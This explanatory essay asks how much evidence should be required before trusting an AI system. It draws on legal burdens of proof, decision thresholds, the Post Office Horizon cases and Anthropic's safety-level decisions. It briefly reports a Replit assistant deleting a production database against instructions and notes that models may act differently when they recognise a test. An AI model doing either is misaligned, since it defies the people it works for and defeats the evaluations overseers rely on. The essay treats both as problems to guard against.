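# Whether to trust an AI system with a task when the evidence of its competence is mixed

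## What a default is, and why mixed evidence makes one unavoidable

People who test, approve or buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems often have to decide whether to trust a system with a task before the evidence shows how well it does that task. In the meantime they rely on a default, which is an assumption about the system's reliability that stands until enough evidence overturns it. When tests are inconclusive, an official who assumes that a system is unreliable until someone shows otherwise will withhold it, while a colleague with the opposite assumption will deploy it. The problem is older than AI. Courts have rules for reaching a verdict on inconclusive evidence, and statisticians and safety engineers have methods for turning a run of tests into a degree of confidence. Both are relevant to AI systems, though neither fits them perfectly.

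### Acting before the answer is in

*On the Differences Between Practical and Cognitive Presumptions* (Bodlović, 2021) describes two people, Anne and Jim, about to leave home on a cloudy winter day. Anne looks out of the window and puts the chance of rain at about half. She checks a fairly reliable forecast, which also gives 50%. They have to leave now, and must either take an umbrella or go without one. Anne takes it, because she would rather carry an umbrella for nothing than get soaked. Bodlović calls "It will rain" a practical presumption in this case, meaning a proposition that someone acts on, under uncertainty and time pressure, for a purpose other than finding out the truth.

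Anne still puts the chance of rain at half, so she doesn't believe that it will rain. As Bodlović points out, the forecast supports "It will not rain" just as well. Since the evidence can't decide between the two presumptions, she chooses by judging which mistake would be worse. In much the same way, how much proof to ask of an AI system depends on how bad it would be to deploy it wrongly and how bad it would be to refuse it wrongly.

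Someone deciding about an AI system is in Anne's position. Confidence comes in degrees, but the system either goes into use or it doesn't. Waiting for better tests is often wise, but it means withholding the system meanwhile, and whoever would have gained from it goes without. The decision-maker can also use the system on only a tenth of the cases, or have a clerk check each of its answers. They then have to judge whether the evidence is good enough for use *under those conditions*, and if that evidence is inconclusive too, they will again have to rely on some assumption to decide.

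The default is often unwritten. A procurement committee that approves any system to which no member objects has a default of trust, whatever its official policy. Srivastava and Sah (2026) argue in *The AI Evaluability Gap* that organisations which cannot tell whether their evidence is sufficient either deploy too much and accept unmeasured risks, or invest too little and forgo unmeasured benefits. They do not count cases, so their diagnosis leaves open which course is more common. They propose designing systems that generate, maintain and renew the evidence such decisions need. They also ask organisations to set in advance the level of confidence a decision requires, which at least makes the default explicit.

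A default can decide a case by itself. Andrew Ondecko sought disability benefits for black lung disease after working in coal mines for 31 years. An administrative judge found the two sides' evidence equally strong on whether he had the disease and whether he was totally disabled. She awarded him benefits under the Department of Labor's "true doubt" rule, which gave ties to the claimant. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the rule, six votes to three, in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), which covered his claim and one other. Nobody had produced new medical evidence since the award, but the Court held that under the Administrative Procedure Act the party seeking an order has the burden of persuasion, so a tie goes against the claimant.

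### Capability and reliability

A default about an AI system concerns its reliability, which people easily confuse with capability. A system has a capability if it can do a task at all, under favourable conditions. For example, a system that correctly adds up a claimant's income from a clean and complete file is capable of that task. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) also distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. On that view, a single success can be strong evidence of a capability, while a single failure may mean only that the conditions were wrong.

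Reliability is how often a system does a task correctly under the conditions in which people will use it. The same system might get the income right on 97 of every 100 files that reach the office, including those with bad scans or missing pages. Its failure probability, the chance that it fails on one use, would then be 3%, though tests can only estimate that number.

An AI system can become much more accurate without becoming much more reliable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, recall an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. They ran 15 models on two benchmarks and found that two years of rising accuracy had brought only small gains on their measures of reliability. One of those measures is how consistently a system succeeds or fails when it repeats a task.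 The researchers run each task several times, take the share *p* of runs that succeed, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. The score is 1 if every task either always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if every task succeeds half the time. Suppose two systems each succeed on 80% of runs. The first always solves the same four-fifths of the tasks and scores 1. The second solves every task four times out of five and scores 0.36. An office could learn which cases the first system fails and send them to a clerk, but it could not do that with the second, because any case might go wrong.

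For most purposes here, the plain success rate is enough if someone has specified exactly what it measures. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, say that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, stated operating conditions, and evidence gathered for the exact configuration in use. In their view, average benchmark accuracy measures only capability. They add that if the vendor changes the model, the instructions or a connected tool, the old results may no longer hold, and someone has to retest whatever the change affects.

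### Burdens, presumptions and priors

Lawyers have the most exact vocabulary for defaults, partly because they long confused two of the terms. "Burden of proof" used to mean either of two duties, and the U.S. Supreme Court had to distinguish them before it could decide Ondecko's case.

The burden of production is the duty to put forward some evidence before anyone considers an issue. A vendor who promises high accuracy but hands over no test results has not met it. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* explains that a plaintiff who has this burden loses if nobody introduces any evidence.

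The burden of persuasion determines which side loses if the decision-maker remains unconvinced. The "true doubt" rule had placed this burden on those who opposed Ondecko's claim. Courts need such a rule because they do not allow themselves to report a probability. Lord Hoffmann explained in *In re B (Children)* (2008), a House of Lords case about care proceedings, that a judge cannot find that a disputed event *might* have happened, because the law is "a binary system in which the only values are 0 and 1". The burden of proof resolves any remaining doubt. An engineer who assesses an AI system can report a probability, but the manager who reads the report still has to choose whether to give the system the task.

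The standard of proof is how convinced the decision-maker must be. A criminal court convicts only if it is sure beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil court usually asks only whether a claim is more likely true than not. The standard is separate from the burden of proof. An agency could require the proponent (the party that wants to rely on a system or its output) to do the persuading, and still set either a low or a high standard.

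A rebuttable presumption is a fact that the decision-maker takes as true until the other side brings evidence against it. Ondecko benefited from one: if a miner had black lung disease and had worked at least ten years in the mines, the judge had to presume that the work had caused it. Some courts have similarly presumed that a computer was working properly. *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics* (Crummey, 2025) treats legal presumptions as practical instructions to act as if something were so until the evidence justifies acting differently, which is very close to what "default" means here.

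How much a presumption protects a party depends on which burden it shifts. Under *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, one of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the party against whom a presumption is directed must produce evidence to rebut it, but the burden of persuasion stays with the party who had it originally. If a court applied such a presumption in favour of a vendor who had the burden of persuasion, the vendor's critics would have to produce evidence, but the vendor would still lose if the judge was undecided.

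The last term, prior, comes from statistics and means the assessor's beliefs about the failure probability before seeing the test results, stated as probabilities. Someone who has examined many document-reading systems might start 70% sure that a new one fails on no more than 5% of files. They would then use the test results to raise or lower that 70% by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

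A default governs action, so it differs from a statistician's prior, which is a belief. Anne believed that rain was as likely as not but acted as if it were certain. Similarly, an assessor can think that a system is probably good enough and still recommend against it, because the standard requires more confidence than that. Some legal presumptions have a basis in what usually happens, such as Bodlović's example, the presumption that a person who has been missing without explanation for a set number of years is dead. But the presumption of innocence doesn't rest on any estimate of how many defendants are innocent.

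### Three kinds of mixed evidence

Evidence about a system can be mixed because there is too little of it, because it conflicts, or because it comes from a different task or setting. Panels that write medical treatment guidelines rate the certainty of evidence using GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has a separate heading for each of these problems.

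*Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats too little evidence as imprecision. The data are compatible with a range of values wide enough to include both some that would justify going ahead and some that would not. More data of the same kind usually fixes this, but not every gap is a matter of sample size. Srivastava and Sah imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. The first introduced the model through a randomised rollout, logs every case in which a clinician overrides it, and monitors for drift. The second let clinicians use it as they liked and has only the accuracy figure. Ten thousand more cases at the second hospital would make that figure more precise without showing whether patients do better than they did before.

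*Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) covers conflicting evidence, or inconsistency, in which several studies address the same question but their results differ. The results may differ because of chance, a flaw in one of the studies, or a real difference between the groups studied.

Evidence from another task or setting is indirect, and *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes indirect evidence from conflicting evidence. If a drug's trials included both old and young patients, a reviewer can check whether the effect differs with age. If nearly all the patients were young and the question is about the old, the reviewer can't make that comparison and has to argue from biology, or from similar conditions, that the result carries over, which is a less secure inference.

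Evidence can abruptly stop applying to the case at hand. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody treatments reduced deaths from covid-19, and the World Health Organization recommended them. Then the omicron variant spread, and laboratory work showed that the antibodies neutralised it much less well. With no new trials available, a guideline panel concluded that the old ones had become very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against the treatments. Customers face a similar problem when an AI vendor replaces the model behind a product, because their test results are still sound but came from a different system.

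Indirect evidence can still be valuable. Guyatt and colleagues describe reviewers who wanted to know how much bleeding mechanical heart valves cause in dialysis patients, since people with such valves need long-term anticoagulants. The direct studies were very weak, so the reviewers turned to five trials of the anticoagulant warfarin in other patients, which showed about three times as much bleeding as with a placebo. They rated this evidence as moderate certainty, even after downgrading it because it came from a different population.

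### The benefits agency

A single fictional case will serve from here on. A public agency pays benefits and sometimes pays people too much. Its clerks look for overpayments by reading claim files. A vendor offers an AI system that reads the files and flags the overpayments, and the agency has decided that it will accept an error rate of at most 5%. An error is any file on which the system gives the wrong answer, whether it flags a payment that was correct or passes over one that was too high. (This is a crude limit. If only 4 files in 100 contained an overpayment, a system that never flagged anything would meet it. But agencies do set limits like this, and a single figure keeps the arithmetic clear.)

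The agency has three results in front of it.

| Test | Files | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's test | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| Outside study of another agency's files | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| Local pilot | 60 | 0 | 0% |

The vendor's test is by far the largest, and its 3% result is well inside the limit. But the vendor ran the test and has an interest in the result. The agency would also want to know how closely those 1,000 files resemble its own.

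The outside study has no such conflict of interest, and its 12% is more than twice the limit. But its files came from another agency, which may have different forms and benefit rules, and worse scans. The system could be as bad as the study suggests on those files and still be acceptable on these.

Only the pilot used the agency's own files, and the system made no mistakes in it. But the pilot covered just 60 files. A borderline system, with a true error rate of exactly 5%, would make three errors in that many files on average, compared with none for a perfect system. Even so, the pilot result is hard to reconcile with the outside study, because a 12% error rate would produce about seven errors on average.

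This case therefore has all three kinds of mixed evidence. The pilot is small, the outside study (and possibly the vendor's test) comes from another setting, and the error rates fall on both sides of the limit. Two of the three results favor the system but the only independent study does not, so managers on either side can cite evidence. While they argue, the clerks keep reading the files by hand, with an error rate nobody has measured.

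## How the cost of each mistake sets the proof required

Two managers at the benefits agency could agree on how likely the system is to meet the 5% limit and still disagree about whether to use it. One worries about claimants who would get a demand for money they do not owe, while the other worries about the overpayments that clerks miss every week. They put different costs on the two possible mistakes, and we can use those costs to calculate the probability that each manager should require.

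### The decision threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a system is adequately reliable, which for the agency means that it errs on at most 5% of files. Let *A* be the loss from deploying an inadequate system, and *B* the loss from withholding an adequate one.

An agency that deploys makes a mistake only if the system is inadequate. Its expected cost, meaning the cost of the mistake multiplied by its probability, is (1 − *p*)*A*. An agency that withholds makes a mistake only if the system is adequate, so its expected cost is *pB*. Deploying is cheaper on average when (1 − *p*)*A* is less than *pB*, which rearranges to:

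*p* > *A*/(*A* + *B*)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, and some ratios put it close to the standards of proof that courts use.

| *A* : *B* | Decision threshold | Nearest legal standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | Civil ("more likely than not") |
| 2:1 | 67% | None in common use |
| 3:1 | 75% | "Clear and convincing" evidence, used in some US cases |
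| 9:1 | 90% | Criminal ("beyond reasonable doubt"), roughly |

The civil standard fits cases where both kinds of error are equally serious. The best rule is then the one that produces the fewest errors, so it sides with whichever party is more likely to be right. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) quotes Justice Harlan of the U.S. Supreme Court, who gave this reason in 1970. Harlan wrote that in a suit over money, a wrong verdict for the defendant is generally no more serious than a wrong verdict for the plaintiff, whereas convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.

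The numbers in the table are less exact than they look. Courts have never fixed a percentage for reasonable doubt. The maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%. Kaplow uses 95% as an illustration, which implies a ratio of 19:1. In *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, Cheng (2013) disputes even the usual description of the civil standard as a probability above 0.5.

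High stakes don't by themselves raise the standard of proof. As Kaplow points out about criminal trials, grave consequences make wrongful acquittals worse as well as wrongful convictions, and if both harms grow in proportion, the standard stays the same. An official who wants more proof for a hospital's system than for a benefits agency's because lives are at stake has to show that wrongly trusting the hospital's system would lose more lives than wrongly rejecting it.

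In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, the philosopher Jeffrey (1956) applies the same reasoning to a skater who thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, which gives it an 80% chance of holding. If a dunking is as bad as an afternoon's skating is good, the skater should try the ice, because the chance of it holding only needs to be above 50%. If a dunking is five times as bad, the threshold rises to 83%, and the skater should stay on the bank even though the estimate is still 80%.

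Both costs are relative to the alternative, which at the agency is leaving the files to clerks whose error rate is unknown. If the clerks err on 8% of files, a system that errs on 6% would fail the agency's limit but still be an improvement, so deploying it might do no harm. The agency can't put a sensible figure on *A* until it has tested its clerks. *A* is also an average over all the ways the system could be inadequate, from an error rate just above 5% to one of 30%.

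### When another test is worth the wait

The managers can test the system further before deciding whether to deploy it. Suppose that the contract would run for two years, and that over that time using an inadequate system would cost the agency $240,000 and going without an adequate one would cost it $120,000. Both costs build up evenly over the two years. The threshold for deploying is then 67%. Suppose also that the managers are 80% sure that the system is adequate. (These figures are invented, and the 80% doesn't come from the agency's three test results.) Without another test, they should deploy, at an expected cost of 20% of $240,000, or $48,000.

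Now suppose the managers can use a better test, which 90% of adequate systems pass and only 20% of inadequate ones. There is an 8% chance that the system is adequate but fails, and a 4% chance that it is inadequate but passes. After a pass, the managers would be about 95% sure that the system is adequate and would deploy it. After a failure, they would be 33% sure and would withhold it. Their expected cost falls to $19,200, which is 4% of $240,000 plus 8% of $120,000. An instant, free test would therefore be worth $28,800 to them.

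While the managers wait for a real test's result, the agency goes without a system that is probably good, at an expected cost of $4,000 a month (80% of $5,000). Once the result is in, the expected cost drops to $800 a month for the rest of the two years. If the test takes *m* months, the total expected cost in dollars is 4,000*m* + 800(24 − *m*), or 19,200 + 3,200*m*. This is below $48,000 if the test takes less than nine months, or less than four if the test also costs $16,000 to run.

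Delay matters much less to managers who would otherwise withhold the system. If they were only 60% sure, the clerks would be reading the files during the test anyway, and waiting would only shorten the time in which a good result could be useful. Some tests are worthless because no result would change the decision. Managers who were already 98% sure would still be 86% sure after a failure, so they would deploy the system either way and might as well save the fee.

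A stricter threshold makes one kind of mistake less likely but the other more likely, whereas more test data can make both less likely. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) makes this point about animal studies of dioxins, a family of toxic pollutants. Douglas also notes that a two-year cancer study with just 200 rats cost roughly $3 million, so regulators usually had to set a threshold and accept the errors.

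### Whether the costs belong in the assessment

Philosophers of science have argued for some 75 years about whether estimating *p*, which might be an evaluator's job, can be fully separated from supplying *A* and *B*, which might be a manager's.

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that accepting or rejecting hypotheses, which is part of a scientist's work, involves moral judgment. No evidence verifies a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and Rudner held that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

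Jeffrey replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept them, and leave the decisions to others. Suppose a laboratory has tested a sample from a batch of polio vaccine. How sure it should be before accepting that the batch is free of live virus depends on whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, and the hypothesis doesn't specify which. This objection is a strong one for AI systems, because a vendor sells the same product to many customers. Before certifying a document reader as "reliable", an evaluator would need to know whether the customer meant to use it to sort post or to cut off people's benefits.

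Rudner anticipated this objection and replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.8 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8, and so must still decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. This reply looks weaker than his original argument, because the scientist can also report uncertainty about the 0.8 without deciding that it is high enough for any purpose. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that critics found real faults in Rudner's case but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. She argues that these scientists have to make value judgments for practical reasons, because they must put their results into a form that policymakers can use.

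The best evidence against a clean division is a case Douglas describes, a study of dioxin in rats that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978 and regulators relied on heavily. Pathologists have examined the same slides of rat liver at least three times and counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990 a contractor assembled seven pathologists at the paper industry's request. They could not agree on how to classify what they saw, so they settled it by majority vote. Maine relaxed its rules after that count. Dioxin will look safer than it is if a pathologist calls every doubtful growth harmless, and more dangerous than it is if they call them all cancerous. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have fully solved the problem, because most of the doubtful cases were at the two higher doses, where the liver damage was plain to see.

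Whoever marks an AI system's answers faces the same sort of choice, such as whether to count it as an error when the system flags a real overpayment but gets the amount wrong. The reported error rate depends on that choice, which has already been made by the time a manager multiplies anything by *A* or *B*.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) defend the older view in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* They argue that a statistical threshold settles only whether the data contain a real effect, and that scientists need many other kinds of evidence before they accept a theory. Scientists who disagree about evidence can hope to agree eventually because they share an interest in the truth, but people who disagree about social values have no such common ground. Building those values into the findings would therefore make the findings harder to justify and invite wishful thinking. This argument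 does not undermine the decision threshold, which is a rule for action, because Uygun Tunç and Tunç keep scientific judgments separate from practical ones.

When the decision is about one system, disclosure resolves much of this dispute. The evaluator can report a probability without a verdict, list the doubtful files, and give the error rate both with and without counting them as errors. The managers can then see whether the doubtful files affect whether the system meets their threshold. They still won't see some of the evaluator's choices, such as which files to test, but they will miss far fewer than if the evaluator had reported only that the system was "reliable".

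### How the rule changes behaviour

So far the costs and the probability have been fixed before anyone applies the rule. Kaplow's main complaint about legal standards of proof is that they also take these as fixed. A court that asks only how likely it is that this defendant did wrong ignores how people change their behavior depending on how easily courts hold them liable.

A lower standard of proof deters a larger number of harmful acts. It also discourages harmless, useful activities that might get people wrongly blamed, as when doctors turn away high-risk patients. Kaplow calls this chilling. The best standard balances the two effects, so it depends on how many people a small change in the standard would sway and on how much good or harm their acts do. These factors have little to do with whether a particular defendant is more likely than not to be liable. Courts should demand very strong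 evidence when the harmful acts do little damage and are hard to deter while a lot of useful activity is at risk, and accept weak evidence in the opposite case.

A stricter standard of proof can even increase the number of innocent people whom courts convict. Suppose that police investigate 10,000 crimes a year and 2% of the investigations end in a wrongful conviction, for a total of 200. Legislators then raise the standard of proof. The rate falls to 1.5%, but criminals have less to fear, so the number of crimes investigated rises to 15,000 and wrongful convictions rise to 225. Kaplow presents this effect as plausible rather than usual, and admits that the quantities in his analysis are hard to measure. That seriously limits the use of his analysis for setting a standard, but it doesn't justify the 50% rule, which leaves those quantities out.

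Deciding whether to deploy an AI system, however, is mostly a matter of permitting future conduct, as with driving licences, drug approvals and mergers. For those decisions, Kaplow's own rule comes very close to the decision threshold. The regulator multiplies the number of harmful applicants by the probability that such an applicant would produce the evidence at hand and by the average net harm of letting one through. It compares the result with the number of harmless applicants multiplied by the probability of the same evidence from them and by the average benefit lost by refusing one. The numbers of applicants and the probabilities together determine *p*, the average net harm is *A*, and the average lost benefit is *B*.

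This version usefully makes the base rate explicit. If 70 of every 100 applicants were harmful and the evidence didn't help to tell them apart, *p* would be 30%. The consequences of a mistake matter just as much. An examiner should require stronger proof of competence from a driver who will carry hazardous substances than from one who wants an ordinary licence.

Behaviour matters again when the regulator or buyer makes the same kind of decision repeatedly. Drug companies choose what to develop with the approval standard in mind, and Kaplow would add such effects to both sides of the calculation. A government office that regularly buys AI systems can influence vendors in a similar way. If vendors learn that it buys anything with a 50% chance of being adequate, they have little reason to pay for tests that could raise that chance to 90%. If it insists on 99%, some may never build a product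 for it. An office that expects to buy many systems might therefore reasonably set its bar above the threshold for a single purchase, to get better evidence from vendors in future, or below it, to keep them interested, and the formula alone can't determine which is better.

### Precaution, and the harm of withholding

The precautionary principle is the best-known default for activities that might do great damage. Governments adopted a version of it in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental harm. This commitment is fairly modest, because it rules out only one reason for inaction and the words "cost-effective" allow governments to weigh the costs of a measure against its benefits.

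Stronger versions forbid an activity until its proponent has shown it is safe. Taken literally, they set *B* at zero, so the threshold becomes *A*/*A*, or 100%, which no finite amount of testing can reach.

The usual reply is that withholding does harm too. Douglas argues that too little regulation of dioxins damages public health, too much imposes needless costs on industry, and it isn't plausible to care about one and not at all about the other. Sometimes both kinds of harm fall on the same people. Kaplow's example is a drug that helps fewer than half of the patients who take it. If it helps them dramatically and its side effects are mild, a regulator should approve it, and refusing would fail those patients. At the agency, a claimant whose overpayment goes unnoticed for a year may owe a sum that is very hard to repay.

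The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a rule similar in spirit to strong precaution. When nobody can justify a prior, his minimax criterion is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the testing example, the worst outcome costs $240,000 if the agency deploys the system and $120,000 if it withholds it, so the agency would withhold it even if it were 99% sure of the system. This example supports Jeffrey's description of the criterion as a counsel of extreme pessimism, though Wald applied it less crudely, to whole rules for responding to test results.

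Still, the advocates of precaution are right about irreversible harm. An agency that withholds a system this month can deploy it next month, but it can't fully undo a year of wrongful demands. That is a reason to put a high figure on *A* and to test before deploying, but not to leave *B* out.

### When developers assume that a model is capable

It is natural to assume that a system can't do a useful task until someone shows that it can, whereas a cautious developer assumes that its model may be able to do a dangerous task until tests rule this out. The same reasoning applies in both cases. Let *p* now be the probability that the model *lacks* the dangerous ability, *A* the cost of treating a dangerous model as harmless, and *B* the cost of guarding a harmless one. If the ability would help someone build a weapon, *A* might be a thousand times *B*, and the developer would have to be 99.9%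 sure that the model lacked the ability before leaving the safeguards off.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) records a decision of this kind by the company, which develops the Claude models. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) was a set of safeguards against misuse of a model and theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The company's policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also reversed the default by requiring them, as Anthropic explained in its announcement, for any model that the company had *not yet found* to be sufficiently far below that point.

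Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's previous leading model, had been well below the threshold for stricter safeguards. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, did clearly better on some of the tasks used as proxies for weapons work, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried before. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed the stricter safeguards, but it could not rule this out, so it applied them and said it might remove them if later tests cleared the model.

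The company could accept this default because it was still able to release Opus 4, with filters that block a narrow range of material on biological weapons. The filters need extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions, though vetted users can get exemptions. Those burdens make up *B*, and they are small compared with the loss from not releasing the model at all. The same caution is much more burdensome for a developer whose only cautious option is to withhold the model.

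In February 2026 Anthropic faced a similar question about AI research. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the relevant threshold in its policy, but added a caveat about how confidently it could rule this out. Later that month it rewrote the whole policy.

By November, Anthropic was applying the reversed default to models it had not yet built. Its policy has a threshold for AI sharply accelerating the development of further AI, which the company can meet through expected as well as observed acceleration. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* describes an updated version of the company's IPO filing, in which Anthropic expected that it might soon meet the threshold, although it had not found that any current model did. Then, in an amended S-1 filing on 10 November 2026, the company stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and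 the models it expected to build rather than on results from its existing models.

The company has a good reason to act on a forecast. According to UA.News, it warned that AI could speed up development faster than the company could devise and test safeguards, and conceded that it had not always noticed past accelerations straight away. If safeguards take longer to prepare than the danger takes to arrive, a developer that waits for results will act too late. But no test of a current model can overturn a default that rests on a forecast. Outsiders would need to know in advance what slower progress would look like to hold the company to the default or argue that it no longer applies.

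### Why a failed attempt proves little

A developer that adopts the reversed default will find it hard to overturn by testing. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and runs a test that detects the ability 60% of the time when it is present and never gives a false positive. If the model doesn't show the ability, then by Bayes' rule the chance that it has the ability falls only to about 15%. With a test that detects the ability 95% of the time, the chance would fall to about 2%, which is still twenty times too high for a developer that needs to be 99.9% sure the model lacks the ability.

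A test can miss an ability because the testers did not find the right instructions, did not give the model the right tools, or made too few attempts. Douglas points out that if a low dose of dioxin gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred, a study with 50 rats at that dose could not detect it. Even if rats never got cancer from any other cause, a group of 50 would have no tumours about 60% of the time. Similarly, if a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in a hundred attempts, 50 trials will more often than not produce no successes, but someone who can try 500 times has a better than 99% chance of at least one.

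More trials would deal with that problem, but not with a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, Reuters, 2026) quotes the company's prospectus, which calls such awareness "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". The prospectus also warns that developers may discover some abilities only after release, once they have led to a serious incident. When ten tests find no sign of an ability, they are strong evidence that it is absent if each would miss it for an unrelated reason, but the last nine add almost nothing to the first if all ten would miss it because the model recognises tests.

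Failing an easy task is stronger evidence of inability than failing a hard one. A model that can't manage the simple early steps of a dangerous process, even with expert help and its safeguards switched off, probably can't manage the whole process. Tests can therefore clear weak models. But Anthropic found that as models approach its thresholds, determining whether they have crossed them takes longer, and the stricter safeguards have to stay in place in the meantime.

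## How courts decide whether a machine's output can be relied on

How convinced someone should be before relying on a system depends on how bad it would be to trust it wrongly or reject it wrongly. In court, the outcome often also depends on who has to find the evidence, which those consequences don't determine. A party can be right that a machine was faulty and still lose if the law expects that party to prove the fault and someone else has the records.

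Until 2000, criminal courts in England and Wales accepted a computer's output as evidence only if the side offering it showed that the computer was working. Since then, they have assumed that the computer was working unless the other side gives them a reason to doubt it. In United States federal courts, the side offering the output must still go first, as it once did in England and Wales, but the courts require very little proof when no expert witness presents the output. A committee of American judges and lawyers has spent more than three years considering whether to require more when the output comes from AI.

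### Section 69 and its replacement

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 set conditions for admitting any statement in a document produced by a computer. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reprints the two main ones. The party offering the document had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at the relevant time, or that any fault had not affected the document. That party therefore had the burdens of both production and persuasion. If no one offered evidence that the conditions were met, the court excluded the document, even if it was accurate.

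In practice the proponent could meet these conditions quite easily. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the prosecution relied on a Marks & Spencer shop's till rolls, which had no record of anyone paying for the goods in the defendant's possession. A store detective testified that there had been no trouble with the computer, and the House of Lords held that this was enough without a computer expert. But a witness like that can say only that nobody noticed a fault, which is weak evidence that the software worked properly if its faults are hard to notice.

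The Law Commission recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal section 69 and put nothing in its place. It thought the section missed the usual cause of wrong output, which was someone typing in wrong data. It also thought computers were becoming too complex for a witness to vouch for, and that a party who relied on someone else's computer might be unable to find a witness at all. The courts already presumed that ordinary mechanical instruments were in working order, and the Commission expected them to treat computers the same way. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the presumption replaced it the following year.

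Under the presumption, the proponent can submit the document without saying anything about the computer. If the opponent offers no evidence of a problem, the court admits the document and assumes the computer was operating correctly. If the opponent shows that the software *may* not have been functioning correctly, the Ministry of Justice explains, the proponent has to prove that it was. In principle this is a mild rule, similar to the American Rule 301, because the opponent has to produce some evidence but does not have to persuade anyone.

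The case for this rule is that computers usually work and that proving it every time would be slow and expensive. Prosecutors now use digital material in a large share of fraud and sexual offence cases, and in driving cases that courts handle in bulk. According to the ministry, if Parliament restored section 69 today, courts could read it as covering text messages, email chains and social media posts. Prosecutors would then have to find witnesses to vouch for thousands of devices whose reliability no defendant had questioned.

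### How the presumption worked in the Horizon cases

The Post Office introduced the Horizon accounting system in its branches from 1999. Sub-postmasters, who ran most branches under contract, had to cover any shortfall it reported. The Post Office also brought its own prosecutions for theft, fraud or false accounting, and in many of them Horizon's figure was the main evidence that money was missing. Hundreds of the people it prosecuted were innocent. In 2024 Parliament passed a law that overturned around 900 convictions, as Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals* recounts.

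The prosecution still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but the rest of its case depended on Horizon working properly, and the law presumed that it was. Once a court accepted this, it followed that the money was missing, and the sub-postmaster was usually the obvious person to have taken it.

Horizon could have been right almost all the time and still have been poor evidence in these cases. Suppose, using invented figures, that the software wrongly reports a large shortfall at ten of 10,000 branches in one year. It is correct for 99.9% of branches, but if ten other sub-postmasters steal that year, half of the reported shortfalls are false. A prosecutor who looks only at branches with a shortfall is selecting the cases where the software is most likely to have gone wrong, so its good record elsewhere is weak evidence that a defendant's shortfall is real.

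To rebut the presumption, a sub-postmaster needed evidence that Horizon might have been at fault. The Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied the system, had the useful evidence, including the log of known errors, the records of earlier bugs and their repair, and complaints from other branches. The sub-postmaster had a terminal, some paper receipts and a figure they could not explain. Seema Misra, who was jailed in 2010 while pregnant, had an expert witness, but without full access to the records he could only suggest ways in which Horizon might have failed, not show that it had. Many others pleaded guilty, often to a lesser charge, so no court examined the software in their cases.

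In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021) the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It found that the Post Office had known of serious doubts about Horizon but had failed to investigate them or disclose them to defendants. The court held that the Post Office had treated the reported shortfalls as indisputable losses, and so had in effect tried to make defendants prove that no money was missing.

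The presumption gave the Post Office a reason to withhold evidence. When evidence about a system is missing, the court falls back on the default, so a party that benefits from the default gains by keeping the evidence to itself. Under the opposite default, the Post Office would have lost its case by disclosing nothing. A defender of the presumption can still fairly put part of the blame on the Post Office, which already had a legal duty to disclose material that might help the defence. If it had obeyed, defendants could easily have rebutted the presumption.

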